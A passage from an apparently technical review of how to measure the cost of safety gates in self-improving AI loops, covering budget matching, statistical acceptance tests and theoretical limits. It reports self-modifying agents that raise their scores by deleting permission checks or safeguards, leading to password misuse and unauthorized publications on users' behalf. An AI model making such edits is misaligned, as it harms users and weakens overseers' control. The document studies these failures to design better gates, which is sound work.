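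Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what happens in a loop where no proposal is better than the starting system. If the loop keeps every proposal that beats the current score, 99 proposals lead on average to 4.2 accepted changes and a rise of 2.5 standard deviations in the reported score, while real ability stays the same. The calculation assumes that errors in the scores are independent. Testing all candidates on the same tasks gives them some errors in common, which makes the false gain smaller.

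This effect can create a false safety overhead. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points, and a safety gate cuts the number of systems scored by the loop from 100 to 50. The false gain would be about 7.5 points in the unconstrained arm and 6.7 in the constrained one. The constraint would seem to reduce the gain by 0.8 points even if neither loop had improved.

The remedy is to compare the arms on held-out tasks that neither loop used to choose changes or its final agent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a coding agent to modify itself. On the tasks that guided the search, one method gained 42.4 points and the other 27.1. On two other coding benchmarks, the first gained 10.0 and 13.3 points, while the second lost 3.4 and gained 1.6. The gap between the methods shrank much less than the gains did, from 15.3 points to 13.4 and 11.7. The other benchmarks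 also contain different kinds of tasks, so selection noise may not be the main reason the gains were smaller.

A loop can reduce selection noise without testing every design at length. Gideoni and colleagues recommend giving all designs a short test and then giving the top 20% a longer one, which they estimate requires half as much evaluation as giving every design the longer test. With this procedure and a more robust way of comparing scores, independent sampling found a design about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. Both arms of a safety comparison should use the same procedure, or better selection in one arm will look like an effect of the constraint.

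### How often improvement claims have matched budgets

Chen and colleagues' paper is mainly an audit of research on recursive self-improvement. They found 90 studies that describe their own system as recursively self-improving and report an experiment. Of these, 26 claim to improve both the final product and the improver, which is the part of the system that proposes changes. For 23 of the 26, they found a comparison relevant to the claim about the improver, and the proposed process won in 22. The exception was a system called STOP, whose improved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

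The audit's full table gives the design of each comparison and whether the study stated that the budgets were equal:

| Type of comparison | What differs between the runs | Equal budgets stated | Unequal or not stated | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same start | An earlier or a later improver works on an identical system | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Evolving or frozen | The improver can change in one run but not in the other | 5 | 2 | 7 |
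| Other | For example, a fixed evaluator or a different method | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| No comparison | | | | 3 |
| All studies | | 14 | 9 | 26 |

Fourteen of the 26 studies had a comparison with matched budgets. In the other nine comparisons, the winner may have had more compute. Researchers are also less likely to publish a system that lost, so 22 wins out of 23 would be weak evidence even if all the budgets had matched. Papers can be vague about whether budgets matched. Two sets of codes for these comparisons disagreed in 16 cases, and in half of those they differed only on whether the paper had stated equal budgets.

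The audit gives most weight to the same-start design because a later improver usually works on a different system from an earlier one. In its example, any improver gains 0.1 starting from system A and 0.8 starting from system B. If the earlier improver worked on A and the later one on B, the later one would seem far better, although the two were equally good. This could happen even if A and B had the same starting score. The test of MetaRSI, one of the audited systems, avoided this problem because the original and updated improvers worked on separate copies of one system with the same budget. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

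A safety comparison that runs the whole loop twice, once with the safety constraint and once without, is closer to the evolving-or-frozen design. That design suits measuring safety overhead because the operator wants to know the total effect over the run. To find out whether the constraint also made the system worse at improving itself, the experimenter could apply the final improver from each arm to copies of the same agent.

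### What to hold equal

"Equal budgets" can refer to several different quantities, each of which leaves something out:

| Held equal | What the comparison can hide |
| --- | --- |
| Proposals | Safety checks, and differences in the cost of writing and testing each proposal |
| Model calls | The length of prompts and answers, and checks that don't use a model |
| Tokens | Price differences between models, and the compute used to run code and tests |
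| Money | Changes in price, discounts and waiting time |
| Wall-clock time | The number of processors that each arm uses at once |

In the simple-baselines study, the simple searches took one to three hours per maths problem because they could run many programs in parallel, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten hours on the same $20 budget. The two methods in *Mendel Gödel Machine* each had 200 evaluations and 24 self-modifications. Liu and colleagues report that the numbers of tokens used by these operations were of a similar order of magnitude, so one method could still have used several times as many tokens as the other.

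For a safety constraint, the most important choice is between proposals and money. Suppose each proposal costs $1 to write and test, and the constraint adds a check that costs $0.25:

| Held equal | Unconstrained arm | Constrained arm | Outcome gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 proposals | 60 points for $100 | 59 points for $125 | 1 point |
| $100 | 60 points from 100 proposals | 57 points from 80 proposals | 3 points |

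When both arms make the same number of proposals, the cost of the check isn't counted, so the 1-point gap comes only from changes to the search. When both arms spend the same amount of money, the constrained arm also makes 20 fewer proposals, which widens the gap by another 2 points. An experimenter should report both gaps, because a cheaper check would reduce only those additional 2 points.

Since both gaps depend on the budget, they should come with full curves, which are easy to estimate for independent sampling. If c of n sampled programs reach a given score, and the budget pays for k programs, the chance that at least one of the k reaches it is

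P = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2,000 programs, of which 10 reach the score, a budget for 200 programs gives a chance of about 65%. One large sample therefore provides the whole curve. A self-improvement loop has no such shortcut, because each round depends on the previous ones, and estimating its curve requires repeated runs.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) provides a reference line for such curves. It uses Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If the best of n independent attempts is compared with the best of m others, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best overall. The odds are therefore n to m, and the difference in rating is 400 × log₁₀(n/m). Ten times the compute adds 400 points on any task, as long as all attempts use the same amount of compute and don't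 tie. A loop whose curve rises more slowly than this gains less from its own history than it would from fresh attempts.

### Evaluation that both arms need

A self-improvement loop can spend much of its budget on tests that it would need even without a safety constraint. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that improves the prompts of agents that review contracts and code. One language model diagnoses failures, a second drafts an edit, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews it. Simple mechanical checks can reject the edit even if the Teacher would approve it. The system then runs its test suite and undoes the edit if the pass rate has fallen.

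In one cycle with 100 test cases, the three models used about 15,000 tokens, while running the test suite used about 45 million. Producing and reviewing the change therefore took about 0.03% of the compute. Wahi had full token counts for only one run and treats the ratio as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

An unconstrained loop that selects changes by their scores would run the same tests, so the 45 million tokens they used are not safety overhead. The constraint adds only the mechanical checks, which use almost no compute, and the Teacher's review, which used some part of the 15,000 tokens. Together they increase the cycle's compute by no more than about 0.03%. If an experimenter counted the tests as overhead, the constraint would seem to multiply the cycle's compute by thousands.

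The experimenter can settle such cases by asking which tokens the loop would no longer use if the constraint were switched off. If the unconstrained loop could choose its changes well enough with 20 test cases, and only the safety rule required the other 80, then about 36 million of the 45 million tokens would count as compute used for safety. Extra test cases can easily use more tokens than extra reviews. Wahi recommends adding a case that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating. In a suite of 100 similar cases, this case would use about 450,000 tokens per evaluation, which is 30 times as many as the three models together but only 1% of the total.

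None of the safeguards rejected anything in this cycle, so its token count doesn't include tokens used on rejected edits. Over roughly 50 cycles, the system recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six of the reversals followed a fall in the pass rate, and those edits would need to be undone in an unconstrained loop too. Each of the six had already gone through a full evaluation. A mechanical check that catches a bad edit earlier can avoid that evaluation, which would reduce the compute used by the constrained arm.

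### One-off costs and lost work

Some constraints need preparation before the loop starts, such as training a monitor or calibrating a threshold. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, show how to count the compute used for this kind of preparation. Their method predicts whether a code edit will help before testing it. To train the predictor, each run tests 96 edits four times on each of 16 tasks, for a total of 6,144 task evaluations.

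Training used 72% of the run's budget of 8,496 evaluations on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems. Because Darzi and colleagues counted training against the budget, the competing method could test 176 new agents, while theirs could test only 24 after training. If they had given both methods 24 agents, the competing method would have had about a seventh as many as it did. The budget counts only evaluations, so it still leaves out the tokens used to draft edits, and the predictor needs eight drafts for each edit it selects for testing.

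*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) reports token totals for complete runs that exclude initialization and the final held-out evaluation. Excluding the held-out evaluation is reasonable because only the experimenter needs it. Initialization should count wherever the constraint makes it use more tokens.

If the constrained arm needs one-off preparation, the compute ratio depends on the length of the run. If preparation takes as much compute as 40 rounds and the rounds themselves need no extra compute, the constrained arm needs twice the compute for a 40-round run but only 10% more for a 400-round run. The report should therefore list the preparation compute separately, so that readers can recalculate the ratio for runs of other lengths.

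The compute total should include interrupted work as well as failed proposals. Ma and Wu (2026), in *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops*, simulated a self-improving system that trains a robot to fold shirts, and interrupted it with 240 crashes. The system recovered the correct result every time, but in 30 cases it repeated a call to the model that plans its work. A total based only on the final state would omit those repeated calls. Their simulator keeps a running total of finished and unfinished training and evaluation compute, and checks it against the budget at every step. Counting interrupted work matters when comparing arms because a constraint may cause more interruptions, for example through time limits.

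### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

Only 20 of the 90 studies in the audit evaluated two or more complete runs of their loop outside the development process. Testing one finished agent many times takes less compute, but it doesn't measure how much the loop's results vary between runs. Measuring that variation requires repeating the whole loop, from the starting system to the final agent.

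Running the arms in pairs that share a random seed, the number that determines random choices such as task order, helps because both arms then get the same easy or difficult conditions, which largely cancel out in the difference between their results. This benefit may fade over a long run, because once the constraint rejects an edit that the other arm kept, the two systems write different proposals and the same random numbers no longer have the same effect.

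*Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (2026) uses five paired runs and calculates a 95% confidence interval from their differences:

mean difference ± 2.78 × s / √5,

where s is the standard deviation of the five differences, and 2.78 is the value from Student's t distribution for five pairs. For the compute ratio, a similar calculation works on logarithms, which treat a doubling and a halving as equally large changes. Here is an invented example:

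| Pair | Baseline units to reach 60 points | Constrained units to reach 60 points | Compute ratio | Outcome gap at 100 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 130 | 1.30 | 6 |
| 2 | 120 | 150 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 90 | 126 | 1.40 | 9 |
| 4 | 110 | 132 | 1.20 | 4 |
| 5 | 80 | 120 | 1.50 | 4 |

The average gap is 5 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 8.3. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting back gives a ratio of 1.33, with an interval from 1.19 to 1.48. The constraint clearly lowers performance in this example, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

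The logarithm method fails if a run never reaches the target score. The bootstrap can be used instead. It draws thousands of random samples of pairs from the results, with repetition, and recalculates the ratio for each sample. The ratio can use compute per successful run, as in the earlier restart calculation. If three of five constrained runs missed the target, about 8% of the samples would contain no successful constrained run. The 95% interval would then have no upper limit, which accurately reflects such data.

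Ma and Wu ran 50 paired simulations with and without one form of self-modification. With it, the system reached its target after an average of 103 simulated GPU-hours. Without it, all 50 runs hit the 160-hour cap before reaching the target. They counted each of these runs as 160 hours and found a difference of 57 hours, with an interval from 54.7 to 58.9. The interval is narrow because it describes only the saving up to the cap. Without self-modification, the system would need at least 1.55 times as many GPU-hours on average, but the simulations don't show how many more. Both versions had the same safeguards, so the difference doesn't measure safety overhead.

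Measuring a small overhead takes many more runs than most studies have. Darzi and colleagues ran each method 12 times. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, their method scored 1.9 points higher than the competing method, but the 95% interval was −0.9 to 4.7 points, so even the direction of the difference was uncertain. With the same variation between runs, narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take nearly 80 pairs of runs.

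## Gates that accept or reject each self-modification

The noise that makes two complete runs hard to compare also affects every decision within a run. An acceptance gate relies on test results rather than a change's true effect, so it can keep a bad change or reject a good one. A bad change that passes may show up later as a lower score or a violation, but the loss from rejecting a good change shows up only in a comparison with another arm. Suppose that 10 of 50 proposals would each add 2 points, and the gate accepts each of those 10 with a probability of 8%. On average, it keeps 0.8 of them and loses 18.4 of the 20 available points, but costs as much to run as a gate that keeps all ten.

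### Two meanings of a bad change

Researchers use "safety" to describe both gates against false improvement, which reject changes that don't really raise the task score, and gates against violations, which reject changes that make the system break a safety rule. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses the share of accepted changes that lower the score too much as its safety criterion, although it tests this on reading comprehension and programming tasks with no prohibited actions.

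Neither gate can replace the other. A perfect gate against false improvement would still keep an edit that raises the score by removing a permission check, because the system really does complete more tasks, while a perfect gate against violations would keep any number of useless edits.

The two kinds of gate should also have different overheads. A gate that rejects false improvements serves the same goal as the unconstrained loop, so it can raise the final score, and its outcome gap may well be negative. A gate that rejects violations is more likely to lower the score because it serves a different goal.

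### How many tests one decision takes

Suppose the current version of an agent solves 50% of tasks and a new version solves 52%. If each version attempts its own random sample of tasks, the number needed per version is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, z_α depends on how often the gate may accept a useless change, and z_β on how often it may miss the real gain. For a one-sided error rate of 5%, z_α is 1.645. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain (80% power), z_β is 0.84. The formula then gives about 7,700 tasks per version.

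That error rate applies to one decision. Keeping the chance of any false acceptance to at most 5% over a loop of 50 such decisions means allowing only 0.1% for each. This raises z_α to 3.09 and the sample to about 19,300 tasks per version, or 1.93 million task attempts over the whole run.

Giving both versions the same tasks helps because only the tasks on which they disagree contain any information about which is better. If q is the share of such tasks and g is the gain, the paired test needs

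n = (z_α + z_β)² × (q − g²) / g².

With disagreement on 10% of tasks, this comes to about 1,540 tasks at the 5% error rate and 3,850 at 0.1%. Pairing saves nothing if the agent's results are mostly random. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would disagree with an exact copy of itself on half of the tasks.

Most self-improvement loops use far smaller samples. The second stage of testing in the Darwin Gödel Machine uses 60 tasks per version. With that many tasks, an unpaired test at the 5% level would detect the 2-point gain only about 8% of the time.

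### Limiting the chance of any false improvement

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026) replace the proof with a statistical test, an idea they first proposed in a 2025 preprint. They aim to set a fixed limit, such as 5%, on the total chance of ever accepting a change that fails to improve the score.

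To do this, they divide the total among the attempts. In one version, attempt k may use an error rate of

α_k = 0.05 / [k(k + 1)],

which is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These rates add up to no more than 5%, however long the loop runs. Failed attempts use up their share too.

The test works like a series of bets that the candidate is better. The evidence starts at 1, and after each test task the gate multiplies it by 1 + λX. X is 1 if only the candidate solves the task, −1 if only the current version does, and 0 if they tie. The stake λ is between 0 and 1. If the candidate is no better, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the gate can check the evidence repeatedly and accept the candidate as soon as it reaches 1/α. With λ = 0.25 and no losses, the first attempt needs 17 wins and the tenth needs 35.

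The guarantee holds only if the experimenter fixes the candidate before drawing the test tasks and the system cannot change its evaluator or the record of the budget. It also covers only the chosen score, so it does not cover violations unless the score counts them.

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a program that estimates the areas under 36 curves and can change only the number of intervals it uses. They knew the correct results for every setting, so they could tell which accepted changes were real improvements. They ran 2,000 loops of 40 rounds at each of two levels of required precision:

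| Required precision | Gate | Runs with a false improvement | Final score | Paired tests per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | Short screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Confirmation at 5% each time | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Confirmation with a total error budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| 0.0001 | Short screening only | 0% | 60.96% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Confirmation at 5% each time | 0% | 60.96% | 859 |
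| 0.0001 | Confirmation with a total error budget | 0% | 60.96% | 1,021 |

At the looser precision, the error budget raised the final score by 1.84 points over screening alone, but the loop used 8.9 times as many tests. At the stricter precision, it used 3.2 times as many tests with no benefit. Both arms ran for the same number of rounds. The screening arm tested each proposal on only 8 tasks. With as many tests as the error-budget arm used at the looser precision, it could have tested each proposal on about 71 tasks, which might have removed many of its errors.

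In both cases, confirming each change at the ordinary 5% level worked just as well with fewer tests. But in a set of simulations with weaker and noisier effects, the error budget reduced the share of runs with a false improvement from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. At least 98.7% of that reduction came from changes with no effect, which waste a decision but don't lower the score. The loops with the budget also ended with lower scores in all four settings. In one setting, they kept 5.03 good changes per run instead of 5.36 and used 20% more tests.

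Wu and colleagues also calculated that the gate would accept one of the weaker real gains with probability 28.7% at the 5% significance level, but only 4.6% at the level allowed for the tenth attempt. No test limited to the same maximum of 512 observations could have exceeded 14.6% at that stricter level, so a better test would have recovered only part of the drop from 28.7%.

Confirmation can also take very little time. In a demonstration on an image classifier, the loop proposed a lower learning rate twice and compared the new and current classifiers on 25,000 images each time. The first proposal won on 3,941 images and lost on 954, and the gate accepted it. The second won on 401 and lost on 405, and the gate rejected it. The two confirmations took 63 seconds in total, adding about 0.4% to the 4.1 hours of training. The rejection also gave up almost no performance, because the rejected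 classifier was only 0.04 points better in a final audit. The same number of tests would take far longer with an agent that needs minutes for each task.

### Limiting the share of false improvements

One useless edit among many good ones usually won't ruin a self-improvement loop. Gao and colleagues therefore designed their gate, TRUST, to limit the expected proportion of accepted changes that are bad, whereas Wu and colleagues limit the chance of accepting any bad change. TRUST can become less strict as it accepts more changes.

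The main experiments limit the proportion to 30% over 30 rounds, so each round uses 1 percentage point of the budget by default. The error rate allowed for a test is the round's share of the budget multiplied by one more than the number of changes accepted so far. With the default share, it starts at 1% and reaches 5% after four acceptances. A language model uses the history of the loop to move some of the budget towards proposals that look promising. A poor allocation may make the gate miss good changes, but the limit still holds.

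TRUST also uses betting, but it tests whether the candidate is less than 10 points worse, not whether it is better. With a stake of 0.1, a win multiplies the evidence by 1.12, a loss by 0.90 and a tie by 1.01. Ties count slightly in the candidate's favour because they suggest it isn't much worse, so a change that does nothing can pass given enough tasks. A correction makes the test stricter when it reuses validation tasks, since later proposals may have adapted to them.

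The measure of success is the expected gain over T rounds,

G(T) = E[J(final agent) − J(starting agent)],

where J is the average score over the whole population of tasks. Gao and colleagues prove a lower bound on G(T). It is the total improvement available from the proposed changes, minus a part lost to rejections that shrinks quickly as the number of validation tasks grows, minus the losses from tolerated and mistakenly accepted bad changes. This compares the agent with its own starting point. The overhead of the gate is a different quantity, the greedy arm's G(T) minus TRUST's, where the greedy arm keeps any candidate with a higher validation score.

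The experiments supply that arm. They cover three benchmarks and two language models, with five runs of each gate in every setting. These are averages over the six settings:

| Gate | Gain in points | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Real improvements accepted | Largest fall in score during a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% | 5.0 |
| PACE, which tests each change separately | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 |
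| Statistical Gödel Machine with a Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% | 0.05 |

The outcome gap averages −1.2 points, in favour of the gate. If the runs are treated as independent, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so TRUST may have had no advantage in the final score. TRUST was 7.1 points ahead in one setting and 4.8 behind in another. There is much stronger evidence that TRUST prevented false improvements and temporary losses.

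Surprisingly, a gate can reject six out of seven real improvements and still finish level with the greedy loop. One reason is that the rate counts small and large improvements equally, and large ones pass a strict test more easily. Another is probably that some of the greedy loop's improvements only reversed its earlier losses. If it accepts an edit that loses 5 points and then one that regains them, it has accepted a real improvement but made no net gain.

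The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes in all its runs with the Hoeffding test, and none with a second test. The choice of test explains much of this. The Hoeffding test is very conservative because it makes almost no assumptions about how the results vary. With 200 tasks and a 5% error budget divided equally over 30 rounds, it accepts a change only if the observed gain is more than 25 points. Wu and colleagues used betting tests in their 2026 simulations, so this comparison is better evidence about the Hoeffding test than about the idea of a total error budget.

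TRUST did far better than its guarantee requires. The guarantee would allow 30% of accepted changes to lose 10 points or more, and any number to lose 9 points. The results depend on the correction for reused tasks. On one benchmark, the share of accepted changes that were not improvements fell from 23.3% without the correction to zero with a strong one. The gain was highest with a correction of intermediate strength, at 11.6 points compared with 11.0 without one, but this difference is well within the noise.

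All the gates ran for 30 rounds, but they may not have used the same amount of compute. TRUST stops testing a candidate once it has enough evidence to accept it, but it needs an extra language model call in each round.

### Testing where a lesson does harm

Agents with a long-term memory face the same decision each time they write down a lesson from a task. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, found that such lessons often help on similar tasks but do harm on tasks that only look similar. Their gate requires every lesson to state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, and what result to expect. It then tests the lesson temporarily on three kinds of task, and keeps it only if it passes all three tests:

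| Kind of task | Number | Condition for keeping the lesson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks where the lesson should help | 8 | The average score rises by at least 3 points |
| Tasks designed to make the lesson fail | 16 | It fails on no more than 5% |
| Tasks the agent already solves | 16 | The average loss is no more than 1 point |

If a useful lesson fails only in identifiable situations, the system may narrow its stated scope once and test it again.

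The middle condition in effect requires the lesson to pass all 16 tasks, because a single failure is a rate of 6.25%, which is over the limit. A lesson that fails in 20% of such situations would get through about 3% of the time, and one that fails in only 1% would get through 85% of the time. The gate therefore blocks most lessons that often do harm, but it also rejects about one in seven of those that rarely do.

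In one run, the gate kept 104 of 380 candidate lessons. On average, these raised scores on the target tasks by 10.8 points and failed on 1.3% of the tasks designed to break them. The default settings allow an accepted lesson no failures, so this run must have used different settings, perhaps with more tasks. The gate also rejected 101 lessons that had cleared the 3-point threshold. These failed on an average of 22.8% of the tasks designed to break them, so many were probably harmful, but the average doesn't show how many were good.

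Removing parts of the gate shows what each part contributes. WebArena is a benchmark of tasks on websites, and AppWorld one of tasks across everyday apps:

| Version | WebArena | AppWorld | Failures on designed tasks | Harmful lessons among those kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full gate | 39.8 | 78.8 | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Without the tasks designed to make lessons fail | 37.4 | 75.8 | 18.6% | 10.6% |

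Without these tasks, the agent did worse on both benchmarks and kept about three times as many harmful lessons. The constraint's outcome gap is therefore −2.4 points on WebArena and −3.0 on AppWorld. This is plausible because "harmful" here mostly means harmful to the agent's own performance, so the gate again partly guards against false improvement. The 3.6% rate may be too favourable, because a breakdown by benchmark gives higher rates on 10 of the 14, up to 13.1% on one that tests long-term memory.

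The gate also uses a lot of compute. The agent can propose up to three lessons after each episode, and testing each one on 40 tasks with and without the lesson takes up to 240 task attempts. Leaving out the 16 designed tasks would reduce this to 144. A fair comparison would let the version without them use the other 96 attempts in another way, such as on more tasks where the lesson should help. Tang and colleagues also tried having a language model judge each lesson. Performance fell to 36.7% on WebArena and 74.1% on AppWorld, lower than when the gate left out the designed tasks.

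### Whether strict gates must stop improvement

A strict gate might eventually reject every proposed modification. Two theoretical papers from 2026 describe how this could happen, but both results depend heavily on their assumptions.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study a rule called Two-Gate. It requires a large enough improvement on tasks that the current agent fails, and allows only a limited change on tasks that it solves. To be safe, the rule treats the whole allowance for change as a loss. If scores run from 0 to 1, the rule can't approve another improvement unless the current score J satisfies

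J < 1 − (1 − Z)a − e,

where Z is the failure rate, a is the allowance and e is the measurement error. With simple pass-or-fail scoring, Z equals 1 − J, and the ceiling becomes (1 − e)/(1 + a). An allowance of 10% and a measurement error of 2 points put it at about 89%.

An agent that already solves 92% can gain at most 8 points, but the rule reserves 9.2 points for possible losses, so it would reject even a change that fixed 3 points' worth of failures and broke nothing. Cai and colleagues show that a different rule, which subtracts the losses measured for each candidate, can approve such a change. The ceiling therefore comes from the first rule's pessimistic allowance for losses, and an experimenter who reached that ceiling would have found an overhead of the method, like that of the penalty in the self-training study.

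Improvements become harder to measure near a perfect score because the remaining gains are small. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of tests must grow at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the distance from a perfect score. The bound is low, requiring an average of one test when the failure rate is 20% and u = 0.02. Its growth rate is more useful, since the minimum number of tests doubles each time u halves.

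In their experiment on data-science programming problems, progress stalled for a more immediate reason, as the gate apparently rejected many more improvements than it kept. It approved only two of 288 proposed changes, although about 95 met the target for improvement in repeated tests on separate audit tasks. The gate rejected one change with an estimated contribution of 14.6 points from previously failed tasks, based on the original 48 validation tasks, because the lower confidence bound was 3.8, below the required 5. Later tests on the audit tasks supported a contribution of at least 5.5 points. The figure of 95 is uncertain because each change had only 56 audit tasks.

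Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, makes a more general claim about gates against unsafe changes. Let f_n be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change in round n, and t_n the probability that it accepts a safe one. Bounded total risk means that all the f_n add up to a finite number. Unbounded improvement means that the t_n don't. If safe and unsafe changes look partly alike to the gate, then

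t_n ≤ K × f_n^b,

for some constant K and an exponent b below 1. Making the gate stricter therefore also makes it reject more safe changes. If f_n falls like 1/n² or by any other power of n greater than 1, the t_n also add up to a finite number, and the gate eventually stops accepting changes. The proof assumes that changes vary continuously, that safe and unsafe ones overlap in a particular mathematical sense, and that their distributions stay the same from round to round. If the risk falls more slowly, though still fast enough for a finite total, both conditions can hold at once.

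There is also a limit for a fixed number of rounds. If the gate's evidence follows bell curves for safe and unsafe changes, with centres s standard deviations apart, then out of N safe proposals it can accept at most

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + s),

where B is the total risk budget and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Scrivens works this out for a separation of 1. A separation of 3 gives a very different picture:

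| Safe proposals | Most that the gate can accept, s = 1 | Most that the gate can accept, s = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 2,360 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 39,800 |

Both columns use B = 1, which would allow an average of one unsafe change if every proposal were unsafe. If the evidence comes from independent tests of behaviour, running nine times as many tests would raise the separation from 1 to 3. The conflict between safety and improvement therefore comes partly from having too few tests.

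Wu and colleagues reach a related conclusion for their own gate. With a finite error budget and a fixed limit on how informative each test can be, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, but this no longer follows if the amount of evidence can grow. The evidence may not need to grow very fast, since under their budget, detecting a gain of the same size with 80% power takes only about five times as many tests in round 1,000 as in round 1. In practice, the gains are likely to shrink, which would increase the number of tests needed much more.

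Scrivens proposes using a proof to escape the limit. If a developer has verified one set of weights as safe, with some margin, and knows how quickly behaviour can change as the weights change, all weights within a certain distance must also be safe. A gate that accepts only those never accepts an unsafe change. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model, all 50 changes inside this distance were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 outside it, which the gate would have rejected. "Safe" meant only that the model's ability to predict text had not become much worse, and the distance depended on an estimate of how quickly that ability changes. The theory also measures how many changes the gate accepts rather than how much they improve the system, and a system that must stay near its starting point can make endless small changes without improving much.

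### Changes that remove a spare safeguard

A gate can make every decision correctly by its own tests and still leave a system with less protection. In tests by So and colleagues, an agent has notes that may contain another user's password, and four written safeguards against using it. One labels each note with its owner, and another is an instruction to check any noted password against the agent's own. With the DeepSeek model, either of these is enough to keep misuse at or below 5%. If an edit deletes one of them, the other still keeps misuse that low, so a safety test with four tasks involving another user's password would reveal new harm from the deletion at most 19% of the time.

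So and colleagues measure the lost protection as a margin, which is the smallest number of further safeguards whose removal would expose the agent to harm. The original agent has a margin of 2. They ran loops in which every round proposed deleting a safeguard, with six loops per gate, and then tested the final agents on a weaker model, Qwen3-30B:

| Gate | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Harmless tasks solved | Password misuse with the weaker model |
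| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 36% | 48% |
| Greedy, with 120 safety tests | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 44% | 21% |
| Greedy, with safety tests after removing each safeguard in turn | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 37% | 4% |
| Paired significance test on task success | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 39% | 0.4% |

The last three gates look equally safe with the original model, since none of their loops lost protection. With the weaker model, password misuse ranges from 0.4% to 21% across the three. An experimenter who measured the outcome gap only with the original model would probably choose the gate with 120 safety tests, because it seems to perform best without losing safety. The difference matters only if the operator later changes the model, and perhaps only if the new model is weaker, because the gates' final agents differed by 2.5 percentage points in misuse with two stronger models.

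The paired test did so well in this environment because deleting a safeguard hardly affected task success, leaving few real gains to detect. In the simulated operations service, by contrast, deleting a safeguard can free up steps that the agent needs. Across both environments, the paired test accepted 46 of the 92 deletions that clearly improved task success and 9 of the 292 that did not.

Testing each modification on more tasks can make a gate more likely to accept the removal of a safeguard. When So and colleagues set one safeguard so that it lowered task success by 15 points, all six loops kept it with 20 tasks per decision, and all six lost it with 40. The larger sample made the gate better at detecting real improvements in task success, the only score it used, and deleting the safeguard was such an improvement.

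Keeping the spare protection in the operations service can make the system fail at more harmless tasks. The gate that removes each safeguard in turn kept all its loops protected, but only by retaining three of the four safeguards, which lowered success on harmless tasks by 35 points. Prohibiting edits to the one safeguard that was enough by itself also kept every loop protected and lowered success by only 5 points, but the developers first had to know which safeguard that was.

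## Authorization agents: savings, violations and validation costs together

To evaluate a gate fully, an experimenter must use the same runs to measure the improvement it blocks, the violations it prevents and the cost of its tests. The authorization study by Zhang and colleagues comes close to doing so. In its loop, a language model rewrites small programs that carry out protected actions, such as writing a file or publishing something for a user. The researchers recorded what each version cost to run, whether it did anything unauthorized, and how much testing it needed.

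The starting program, called the founder, already does all its permitted work correctly, so improvement can only mean doing the same work for less. The score is the saving after 12 generations, or rounds of editing:

saving = 1 − C₁₂ / C₀,

where C₀ is the founder's service cost on a fixed workload and C₁₂ is the cost of the program in use at the end. Service cost is a count of operations at set prices. Asking a user for consent costs 12 units, for example, and carrying out the action costs 1.

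### How a saving becomes a violation

The obvious way to reduce these costs is to check less often. A program can store a permission and reuse it until something changes, but this is safe only if the program detects every relevant change. Zhang and colleagues describe a program that stores a decision and checks again only when the access token's version number changes. Suppose the service later lets one user delegate permission to another. Revoking the first user's grant then ends the second user's permission too, but the version number of the second user's token stays the same, so the program keeps acting on a permission that no longer exists. The founder avoids this error because it checks the current permission at every request.

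Failures of this kind occurred in the main experiment even without a new rule. In one recorded case, a program receives four requests to publish, and the user withdraws consent after the second. The faulty program asks for consent once and publishes all four times, using 12 + 4 = 16 units. A repaired version asks every time, publishes twice and refuses twice, using 48 + 2 = 50 units. The faulty program uses 68% fewer units, but two of its four publications are unauthorized.

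The repaired program is also more cautious than necessary. It asks again whenever a global version number changes, and every publication changes that number. It therefore asked before the second request, even though the consent was still valid. Only some of the 34 extra units were needed for safety, and the rest came from using such a crude trigger.

### Six ways to run the same loop

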